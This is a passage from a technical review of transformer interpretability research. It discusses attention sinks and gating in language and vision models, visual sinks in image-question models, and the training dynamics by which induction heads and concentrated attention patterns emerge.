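Sinks become rare only when gates respond to the current vector and act on heads or channels separately. A fixed gate can weaken a head everywhere, but cannot turn it off only in some contexts. If a gate responds to the context but is shared across heads, it cannot turn off one head while leaving the others on. The no-op account predicts this pattern, which is hard to explain if gating suppresses sinks merely by adding parameters or weakening attention overall.

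The gate that depends on the token's embedding had an intermediate effect. The current token is sometimes enough to determine whether a head should act, as may be the case for the apostrophe head. Other heads need information from earlier in the text, which this gate lacks.

Perplexity barely changed in any of these models, so language modelling in general does not require sinks. Rizwan and colleagues failed to reproduce the effect of gating in models with about one million parameters, but results from models that small are weak evidence about models with billions.

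### Gating in vision models

Gating had a different effect on the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues trained for 50 passes through ImageNet. They counted a sink in a head when at least 90% of positions each placed at least half of their attention on the same token. The models had 368 heads in the layers they examined.

| Design | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
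|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| Global pathway with penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| Gate and global pathway with penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The gate removed the no-op sinks, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Fesser and colleagues suggest that once heads have a direct way to do nothing, the model shifts more of its shared computation to broadcast sinks.

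The increase in broadcast sinks is more robust than the loss of no-op sinks. If every position must give the sink at least half of its attention, the gated model still has 1.56 broadcast sinks per image, compared with 0.02 in the standard model. But by that rule the standard model has only 0.02 no-op sinks, so the gate had almost none to remove. Both results come from only one training run per design.

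The global pathway is an alternative route for broadcasting. It combines all tokens into one vector and adds this vector back at each position, in an amount set by a learned gate, so no token has to serve as the sink. In the small broadcast task, adding the pathway alone changed little, and the model continued to broadcast through attention. The training loss was therefore changed to penalize the part of the attention output that all positions share.

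In the vision models, adding the pathway and penalty to the gated model reduced its broadcast sinks by 86%. Without the gate, the pathway and penalty produced the fewest broadcast sinks but also the lowest accuracy, so a model with fewer sinks is not necessarily better. The two models with a pathway also started training with different scaling factors, so the pathway may not account for the whole difference.

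Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that gating makes sinks rare in language models. They identified sinks by attention alone and did not measure the sinks' value vectors, so their results don't show which kind the remaining sinks are.

### Sinks and short contexts

In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models, heads with sinks gave most of their remaining attention to nearby tokens. This suggests that a sink helps a head ignore distant text when only the last few words matter. To test this, the researchers changed which positions counted towards the training loss.

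| Positions in the training loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Models trained on predictions with little context had many sinks, while those trained only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of context had few. The researchers conclude that most sinks develop because training includes short contexts. The model with the lowest sink ratio had a somewhat higher perplexity, perhaps because it learned from only half as many predictions per text. Extending the range of predictions to position 6,144 removed this disadvantage and kept the ratio at 5.8%.

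However, the researchers measured all the sink ratios on texts of 64 tokens, and in the last four models the training loss covered none of these positions. The low ratios show that these models have few sinks at the start of a text, but their heads might still use one at position 3,000. In three of the four models, the massive activations were about eight to eleven times as large as in the standard model. This gives some reason to measure the ratio at the positions used in training, which would show whether the sinks had disappeared.

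### Removing sinks from images

Models that answer questions about images offer another test, because some of their sinks can be removed without retraining. The language model inside them receives the image as tokens alongside the question's text. Besides the usual sink in the text, a few image tokens may attract heavy attention regardless of the question. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, call an image token a visual sink if it lies outside the object in question and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the attention to the image were spread evenly over its tokens.

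The researchers found strong visual sinks in seven of ten models. In the four models where every layer can attend to the whole prompt, the sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the text sink's key, once they had subtracted the average image key. In the other three, all Gemma-4 models, the match was looser (median cosines of 0.56 to 0.87), but it still separated the sinks from other image tokens. When the researchers gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens in the first four models, those tokens received 91 to 97% of the attention to the image. A random key of the same length attracted at most 9%. The direction of the key is therefore enough to create a visual sink.

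To remove the sinks, Zhang and colleagues changed only the component of the sinks' keys along this direction. The next table shows the results for the same four models.

| Model | Attention to the text sink | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.57 to 0.67 | 73% to 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.54 to 0.68 | 73% to 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.44 to 0.65 | 71% to 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.40 to 0.51 | 50% to 50% |

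After the edit, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and the answers hardly changed. Before it, the visual sinks held 29 to 77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3 to 16% of the length of the attention output, because their value vectors were short. Forcing the freed attention onto the image instead of the text sink made the models attend more to the relevant object but did not improve their accuracy. Visual sinks evidently do not take attention that the model needs for the image.

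The three Gemma-4 models behaved differently. Most of their layers attend only to a limited number of recent tokens, and a large image can push the text sink out of reach. Image tokens then take its place. Their values are of ordinary size and make up most of the attention output in those layers. Editing their keys changed the output more and did not remove the sinks. Shrinking the image so that the whole prompt fit within reach moved between a third and half of the question's attention in these layers back to the text.

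The results for the four full-attention models support the no-op account, but they do not show how a model behaves without any sinks, because the text sink remained and took over the function of the others.

### When an induction head has nothing to copy

The no-op account matters most for in-context learning when an induction head finds no match and attends to the start marker instead, as in the models of Elhage and colleagues. This resembles the trigger task, with an earlier occurrence of the current token as the trigger. Ran-Milo writes that the analysis applies almost unchanged when a head has to retrieve a marked earlier token, but leaves the full range of such tasks to later work. An induction head has to find its match by comparing tokens, because none of them is marked. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that induction heads need a sink, but does not prove it.

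Suppose a head gives 1,000 ordinary tokens a score of 0 each and the start marker, which acts as the sink, a score of 10.4. When no token matches, the start marker receives 0.97 of the attention. If one ordinary token resembles a match and scores 7 instead, it receives only 0.03 of the attention. Without the start marker, it would receive 0.52, and the head would promote an unsuitable token. A genuine match needs a score of about 13.9 to receive 0.97. The sink therefore suppresses weak matches, but it also raises the score that a genuine match needs.

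Some heads are inactive on whole kinds of text. Guo and colleagues (2024), whose findings Ran-Milo summarises, describe a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to varied positions in GitHub code but concentrates its attention on the first token in Wikipedia text. They call such heads active-dormant. A sink lets a model keep a specialised head that contributes in some contexts and has little effect in others. During in-context learning, heads for copying or for a particular kind of pattern could therefore act only when they are relevant to the prompt. This single example does not show that few-shot learning depends on such switching.

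Results with gated models suggest that models can use their context well with few sinks. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues extended the context of their models beyond the training length and tested them on RULER, which requires a model to find facts placed in a long text. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The gate may have helped in ways other than removing sinks, so these scores do not show that sinks made the ungated model perform worse.

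Finding a planted fact is also different from learning a task from examples. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report perplexity rather than few-shot accuracy, so their results do not measure such learning either. Perplexity averages over positions, so it could stay the same while predictions improved early in a text and worsened later, which would lower the token-loss difference.

Comparing gated and ungated models trained on the same data, using both few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference, would be a better test than disabling the sinks of a trained model. Deleting the first tokens from the cache, or holding Llama's massive activations constant, damages prediction so badly that few-shot accuracy would probably fall too, so a drop would not settle the question. The gates could provide a further check. If sinks let induction heads do nothing, the gates of these heads should be nearly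 closed at tokens with no earlier occurrence and open where there is a match.

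## How concentrated attention is learned in training

At the start of training, a head spreads its attention almost evenly across positions. Induction heads and sinks must both develop from this state. Often little seems to happen for a long time, and then performance jumps, as in the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues found early in the training of language models. Zucchet and colleagues explain such jumps using a task so simple that two equations describe the whole course of learning.

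### The plateau in a simplified model

Each input in this task consists of $T$ random vectors with $d$ coordinates, and the correct output is $W^* x_T$, a fixed matrix times the last vector. The model outputs $W \sum_t \alpha_t x_t$, so it has to learn the matrix $W$ and learn to put all its attention on the last token. It learns one attention score per position directly, without queries or keys.

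Two numbers then describe the model's progress. One is the lead $\Delta$ of the last token's score over all the others. The other, $w$, measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$; it starts at 0 and equals $\sqrt d$ when the two matrices are the same. The attention weight on the last token is again $\alpha = 1/(1+(T-1)e^{-\Delta})$. Let $g = \sqrt d - \alpha w$ be what is still missing from the last token's contribution, and let $n = w(1-\alpha)/(T-1)$ be the noise that each irrelevant token adds. Training in very small steps then changes the two numbers at the rates

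$$\dot w = \frac{\alpha\, g - (1-\alpha)\, n}{d}, \qquad \dot\Delta = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)\, w}{d}\,(g + n).$$

At the start, $w$ and $\Delta$ are 0 and $\alpha$ is $1/T$. The last token supplies only $1/T$ of what the model reads, so $w$ grows at the slow rate of $1/(\sqrt d\,T)$. Attention does not improve at all, because the rate for $\Delta$ contains the factor $w$. While the output weights are useless, it makes no difference where the model attends. Once $w$ has grown a little, attending to the last token reduces the error, and the extra attention strengthens the signal for $w$. Early on, the equations are approximately

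$$\dot w = \frac{1+\Delta}{\sqrt d\,T}, \qquad \dot\Delta = \frac{w}{\sqrt d\,T},$$

so each quantity speeds up the growth of the other.

With $d = 64$ and $T = 512$, for example, $\sqrt d\,T$ is 4,096. After 410 units of training time, $w$ is about 0.10 and $\Delta$ only 0.005. After 4,096 units, they are about 1.18 and 0.54. By then, the attention weight has risen from 0.0020 to 0.0034, and the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%. The loss curve therefore looks flat, although the model has already made considerable progress toward the solution.

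The time until the loss has fallen by a share $\varepsilon$ is approximately

$$t_\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\big(2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T\big).$$

Ignoring the logarithm, the plateau's length is therefore proportional to $\sqrt d$ times $T$. The approximation holds only near the start, so Zucchet and colleagues also simulated the full equations and measured how long the loss took to fall to a fifth of its initial value. This time grew as $T^{0.99} d^{0.49}$, so doubling the number of tokens roughly doubled it, and doubling the dimension made it about 1.4 times as long.

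After the jump, learning slows again. The output weights stay close to the best values for the current attention. The lead keeps growing, because a softmax weight reaches 1 only with an infinite lead, but it grows more and more slowly.

### How repetition shortens the wait

Words and names often recur within a text. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues placed the relevant token at $B$ positions instead of one. Uniform attention then gives it $B/T$ of the total attention from the start, and the wait becomes proportional to $\sqrt d\,T/B$. In the simulations the wait fell as $B^{-0.99}$, so showing the token four times cut it to about a quarter.

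Repetition across training examples also helps, but for a different reason. Suppose the relevant token is the same special vector in a share $p$ of all examples and random in the rest. The model quickly learns the correct output for this one vector. That is enough to make attending to the right position worthwhile, and the better attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. The predicted wait is proportional to

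$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}}.$$

With $d = 64$ and $p = 0.5$, the denominator is about 4, so the wait again falls to a quarter, but at $p = 0.1$ it falls by only about 17%. The advantage is temporary, because the model later learns the rarer directions more slowly than it would from varied data.

### From the simplified model to Transformers

Unlike a standard Transformer, the simplified model has only one attention head, its attention ignores content, and it learns by plain gradient descent. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also trained small Transformers on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant token can be at any position and is marked by an extra coordinate. These models also went through a plateau and then a jump. The wait before the jump still followed power laws, but with different exponents. The table converts the fitted exponents into the factor by which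 the wait grows.

| Model and task | Context twice as long | Dimension or vocabulary twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Two-layer Transformer, Adam | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| One-layer Transformer, plain gradient descent | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| One-layer Transformer, Adam | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Associative recall | 4.8 | 1.7 |

Most Transformer training uses the optimizer Adam or a close relative. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still move. On the hardest versions of the task, Adam shortened the wait by a factor of almost 100. Showing the relevant token four times cut the two-layer Transformer's wait to about a third. The direction of each effect agrees with the theory, but the exponents depend on the optimizer and details of the task. For example, when the relevant token always had the same position, doubling the context lengthened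 the wait by only about 22%.

Associative recall, in the last row, is closer to in-context learning. The model reads a list of pairs such as "X A, U R, Z Y", followed by "Z", and must answer "Y". Models typically solve this with an induction head, which needs a concentrated attention pattern in each of two layers. Zucchet and colleagues found a single jump, when both patterns appeared together. Doubling the number of pairs made the wait for this jump almost five times as long. They suggest that the wait is so sensitive to the list's length because each pattern is of little use without the other, so the difficulties of learning the two would multiply.

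Here too, as expected, repeating the query within the context made learning up to four times as fast, and drawing the query more often from a small set of tokens made it up to twice as fast. But too much repetition taught the models to pick the most frequent answer in the list, which is correct when the query appears several times but fails on lists without repeats.

### Which parts of an induction head form first

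*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) works out the order in which the two layers learn a similar task. Each prompt contains $N$ item-label pairs followed by one of the items, and the model has to supply that item's label. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and its residual stream keeps the outputs of different layers in separate coordinates.

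With vectors of dimension $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, or about 115,000 for $D = 64$, but its training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace for any $D$. The proof uses symmetry. If the items, labels and positions have no preferred direction, rotating all the data leaves the average gradient unchanged, and only gradients with a very simple structure have this property. A model that starts with all weights at zero therefore keeps that structure throughout training. The proof also assumes that each step averages the gradient over all possible data, but a model trained on random samples ended up with nearly the same structure.

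Only three of the 19 numbers became large, and together they form an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the induction head appeared slightly earlier than when all 19 could change. The table lists the three numbers in the order in which they pass 1/2.

| What the number controls | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| The output passes on the label that the second layer retrieves | Proportional to $N$ |
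| In the second layer, the query looks for the label that carries a matching item | Proportional to $N^2$ |
| In the first layer, each label attends to the item just before it | Proportional to $N^2$ |

The output is learned first because it can improve while attention is still untrained. Uniform attention returns the average of everything in the prompt, which contains the correct label with a weight of about $1/N$. The second layer improves next. Under uniform attention, each position averages over the positions up to and including itself, so an item has its largest share in the average at its own position and the next one, where its label is. The second layer can use this weak trace, again of order $1/N$, to help the query find the right label slightly more often. The two factors multiply, which gives the waiting time of $N^2$. Once the second layer works, the first layer receives a strong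 signal and improves quickly.

Doubling the number of pairs should then quadruple the wait, which is close to the factor of 4.8 that Zucchet and colleagues measured. The agreement may be partly luck, because the proof assumes plain gradient descent in tiny steps, while they used Adam, which reduced the effect of length in their simpler task. The proof also assumes that all vectors are perpendicular, that only the three numbers can change and that the query always repeats the last item.

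*What needs to go right for an induction head?* provides experimental evidence on the same question. In its task, the model sees two labeled handwritten characters, then another character that matches one of them. There are five possible labels, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. During the plateau, the model was right about 50% of the time because it divided its probability between the two labels in the prompt. It had evidently learned to output labels from the prompt before it could tell which of them was correct, which is the order the theory predicts.

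*What needs to go right for an induction head?* investigates the cause of the jump using clamping, which means fixing chosen activations throughout training while the rest of the model learns. The study identifies three parts that each develop smoothly but whose interaction may produce the jump. One part copies the label to the output. Earlier explanations focused on how a head finds the right token and treated copying as easy.

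The study also trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on. Each head could learn the task alone, but later than all eight did together. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest when all eight were active, although the order of the others changed. In the finished model, this head alone was about 98% accurate, as were the other seven together. Much of the redundancy that makes induction heads hard to ablate may therefore come from heads that learned the same thing in parallel.

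### How heads divide several patterns among themselves

A language model needs many attention patterns, and *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies how they are divided among heads. In the paper's task, the next token depends on the previous 12 tokens, which fall into three groups of four that influence it by different amounts. A one-layer model with three heads can solve the task by using one head for each group.

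At first, all three heads moved to the most influential group. Later, one of them moved to the next group, and each head had its own group only near the end. During training, the model's predictions came close to those of a model that could see only four previous tokens, then one that could see eight, and finally approached those of a model that could see all 12. So at each stage, the model learned both where to attend and what to do with the information there.

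Small random differences between the heads' starting weights make this separation possible. When Yüksel and colleagues gave all heads identical starting weights, the heads stayed identical and the model learned only the most influential group. Differences in influence between the groups also matter. With three equally influential groups, the model learned one pattern first and then the other two at the same time.

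Models trained on less data completed fewer stages before their predictions on new data stopped improving. With 600 training sequences, the model gave the least influential group hardly any attention. A model with enough heads can therefore still lack a pattern because its training data did not make that pattern worth learning.

These patterns depend only on position, whereas an induction head must find its target by content. The experiment is still a useful model for Yin and Steinhardt's finding that some heads in language models first scored high on induction and later became FV heads. A head that switches from a pattern many heads share to a less common one would look similar, but nobody has shown that these heads do this.

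### When induction heads appear in language models

In ordinary text, the length of the context has two opposing effects. It makes the relevant token harder to find, but it also gives the model more tokens to predict in each training step and more repeated phrases. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the net effect by training small GPT-2 models with different context lengths $C$ and different numbers of sequences per update, $S$. They took the point at which the best induction score starts to rise as the time of emergence and fitted

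$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{S^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}},$$

where $U$ is the number of weight updates. Each update processes $S \times C$ tokens, so the number of training tokens is about $e^{13.26} S^{0.63} C^{0.38}$.

Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%. This does not contradict the theory, because a sequence in the toy tasks has only one answer to predict, whatever its length, while a longer text provides more predictions to learn from.

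The Pythia models were trained on about 1,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. For these models, the formula predicts that the rise starts at around 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in them at around 1,000 updates, which is consistent with the prediction because they examined only eight checkpoints.

Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. The correlation is somewhat inflated because both counts contain the same factor $S \times C$, which varied from about 500 to 2 million. The number of parameters had no significant effect on the timing.

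With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads had formed after a billion training tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also varied how much of the training text contained a repeated pair of tokens, while keeping context length and batch size fixed. More repetition produced stronger induction heads and a steeper rise, but did not clearly change when the rise began. According to the theory of Zucchet and colleagues, repetition within the context should make the rise begin earlier. The measured trend was in that direction but was not statistically significant, so a modest effect remains possible.

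### Moving later attention patterns into earlier models

The experiments on small models suggest that finding the right tokens is the main bottleneck in learning. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in Pythia language models that other researchers had trained. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size.

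The models were tested on four short tasks: finishing a repeated string, repeating a split word, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person in a sentence with two names. Success on each task was dated to the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the model's most likely prediction. The timing varied widely between seeds. On the string task, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also tended to succeed earlier.

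This seems to conflict with the finding that model size does not affect when induction heads form, but the two studies measured different things. A head can attend to the correct position well before the model ranks the correct token first. In Aoyama and colleagues' example training run, accuracy also rose slightly later than the induction score.

Baherwani and colleagues then patched the attention weights from the first successful checkpoint into the one before, which for most of training is 1,000 steps earlier. They left everything else in the earlier model unchanged, including the values that its heads move. They patched one head at a time, ranked the heads by how much the correct token's probability rose, and then patched the top 16 together. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer heads recovered less. On the string task, the top heads included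 one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to copy, and the model needed both.

The earlier model could therefore already use the information once its heads attended to the right place. This matches the theory, in which output weights improve before attention does. However, the experiment covers only the last interval before success, and the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they tested on. The result is better evidence that correct attention was the last thing the model needed than that it was the hardest to learn.

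The jumps also look sharpest on a single prompt. Different prompts for the same task crossed the threshold at different times, so average accuracy over many prompts can rise gradually even if accuracy on each one jumps. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top 16 heads for different string prompts overlapped about five times as much as random sets of heads would, but far from completely.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained models from scratch on tasks with a known correct attention pattern. In one, each output bit is the parity (odd or even) of a few selected input bits. When they added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the models learned almost at once. This held even with 16 input bits, 8 of them relevant, where ordinary training made almost no progress in 10,000 steps.

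In this parity task with 32 input bits, models could learn to use one bit or all 32, but hardly anything in between, so the most concentrated patterns were not the hardest. There are 32 ways to choose one bit and about 600 million ways to choose 16. Knowing only some of the relevant bits also doesn't help a model predict their parity, so there is no weak signal to start the feedback between attention and output weights. How long a model takes to learn a pattern evidently depends on the whole task, not only on the number of relevant tokens.

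More heads generally helped these models, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. On the handwritten-character task, too, a model with eight heads learned faster than a model with one. Zucchet and colleagues instead found that each doubling of the number of heads made the plateau about 12% longer, but they did not adjust the learning rate for the larger models.

### Whether the structures share a cause

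Zucchet and colleagues list induction heads, function vectors and high-norm tokens as examples of concentrated attention and ask how much sudden learning such attention might explain. If these structures shared a common cause, one theory could predict when each appears.

The sudden appearance of several structures would be weak evidence for the theory, because networks of stacked linear layers with no attention also go through plateaus and jumps. In those networks, each layer's learning depends on how well the others already work. A better test is whether a structure has the features the theory assumes: a few informative tokens, output weights that improve first, and a delay before it appears that depends on context length and repetition.

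| Structure | Does it have to find informative tokens? | Growth during training |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes, in both layers | Abrupt and early |
| FV heads | Partly: they attend to the answers in the examples | Later, with scores that keep rising |
| Attention sinks | No: the content of the token hardly matters | Gradual, according to Baherwani and colleagues |
| Massive activations | No: feed-forward blocks create them | Gradual until weight decay limits them |
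| High-norm patches | No: they are mostly redundant background | Late, and in some models only at large sizes |

Induction heads meet the test best, although the effect of repetition on their timing in ordinary text is still uncertain.

Only one part of the theory applies to sinks, the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in the equation for $\Delta$. It comes from the softmax and applies to any position that a head might attend to. With 512 tokens, the factor starts at about 0.002 and reaches 0.25 when the position has half of the attention, so the same push then moves the score about 128 times as fast as at the start. Attention to a sink should therefore also speed up, but the push must come from something other than information in the token.

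The noise term $n$ in the same equation increases attention to the last token only because this reduces the noise from all the others. Suppose the correct output is zero and the last token is a start marker with a value vector of zero. The term for useful information then disappears, but the noise term remains. Attention will still move to the marker as long as the output weights stay large because they are needed for other inputs. This is the simplest form of the no-op account of sinks. It does not require attention and output weights to improve together, so it is a separate reason for attention to become concentrated.

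In the Pythia experiments, many of the heads whose later attention patterns helped most, especially at early checkpoints, were turning into sinks. Attending more to the first token evidently raised the probability of the correct answer, perhaps because these heads stopped adding unhelpful content. To focus on patterns they could interpret, Baherwani and colleagues removed such heads before ranking the rest. Their main results therefore do not show whether sinks form in the same way as patterns focused on informative tokens.

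Massive activations and high-norm patches concern the length of vectors, so a theory of attention could explain them only indirectly, for instance if sinks form first and the long vectors develop in response. Some models have sinks without massive activations, so this second step does not always follow.

FV heads are the hardest case to judge. The steady rise of their scores seems to be evidence against a sudden origin, but those scores are averages over many prompts and 26 tasks. If each task has a jump at a different time, the average will rise smoothly. Eight checkpoints are also too few to distinguish a jump from gradual growth. However, an FV head must write something useful as well as find the answers in the examples, and a theory about finding tokens does not cover the writing.

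To separate the two parts, an experimenter could patch the attention weights of FV heads from a late checkpoint into an earlier one, as Baherwani and colleagues did for simpler tasks. If few-shot accuracy rises to nearly the later level, the obstacle was finding the answers in the examples, and FV heads would fit the theory. If accuracy hardly changes, training had probably not yet settled what the heads write or how later layers use it.
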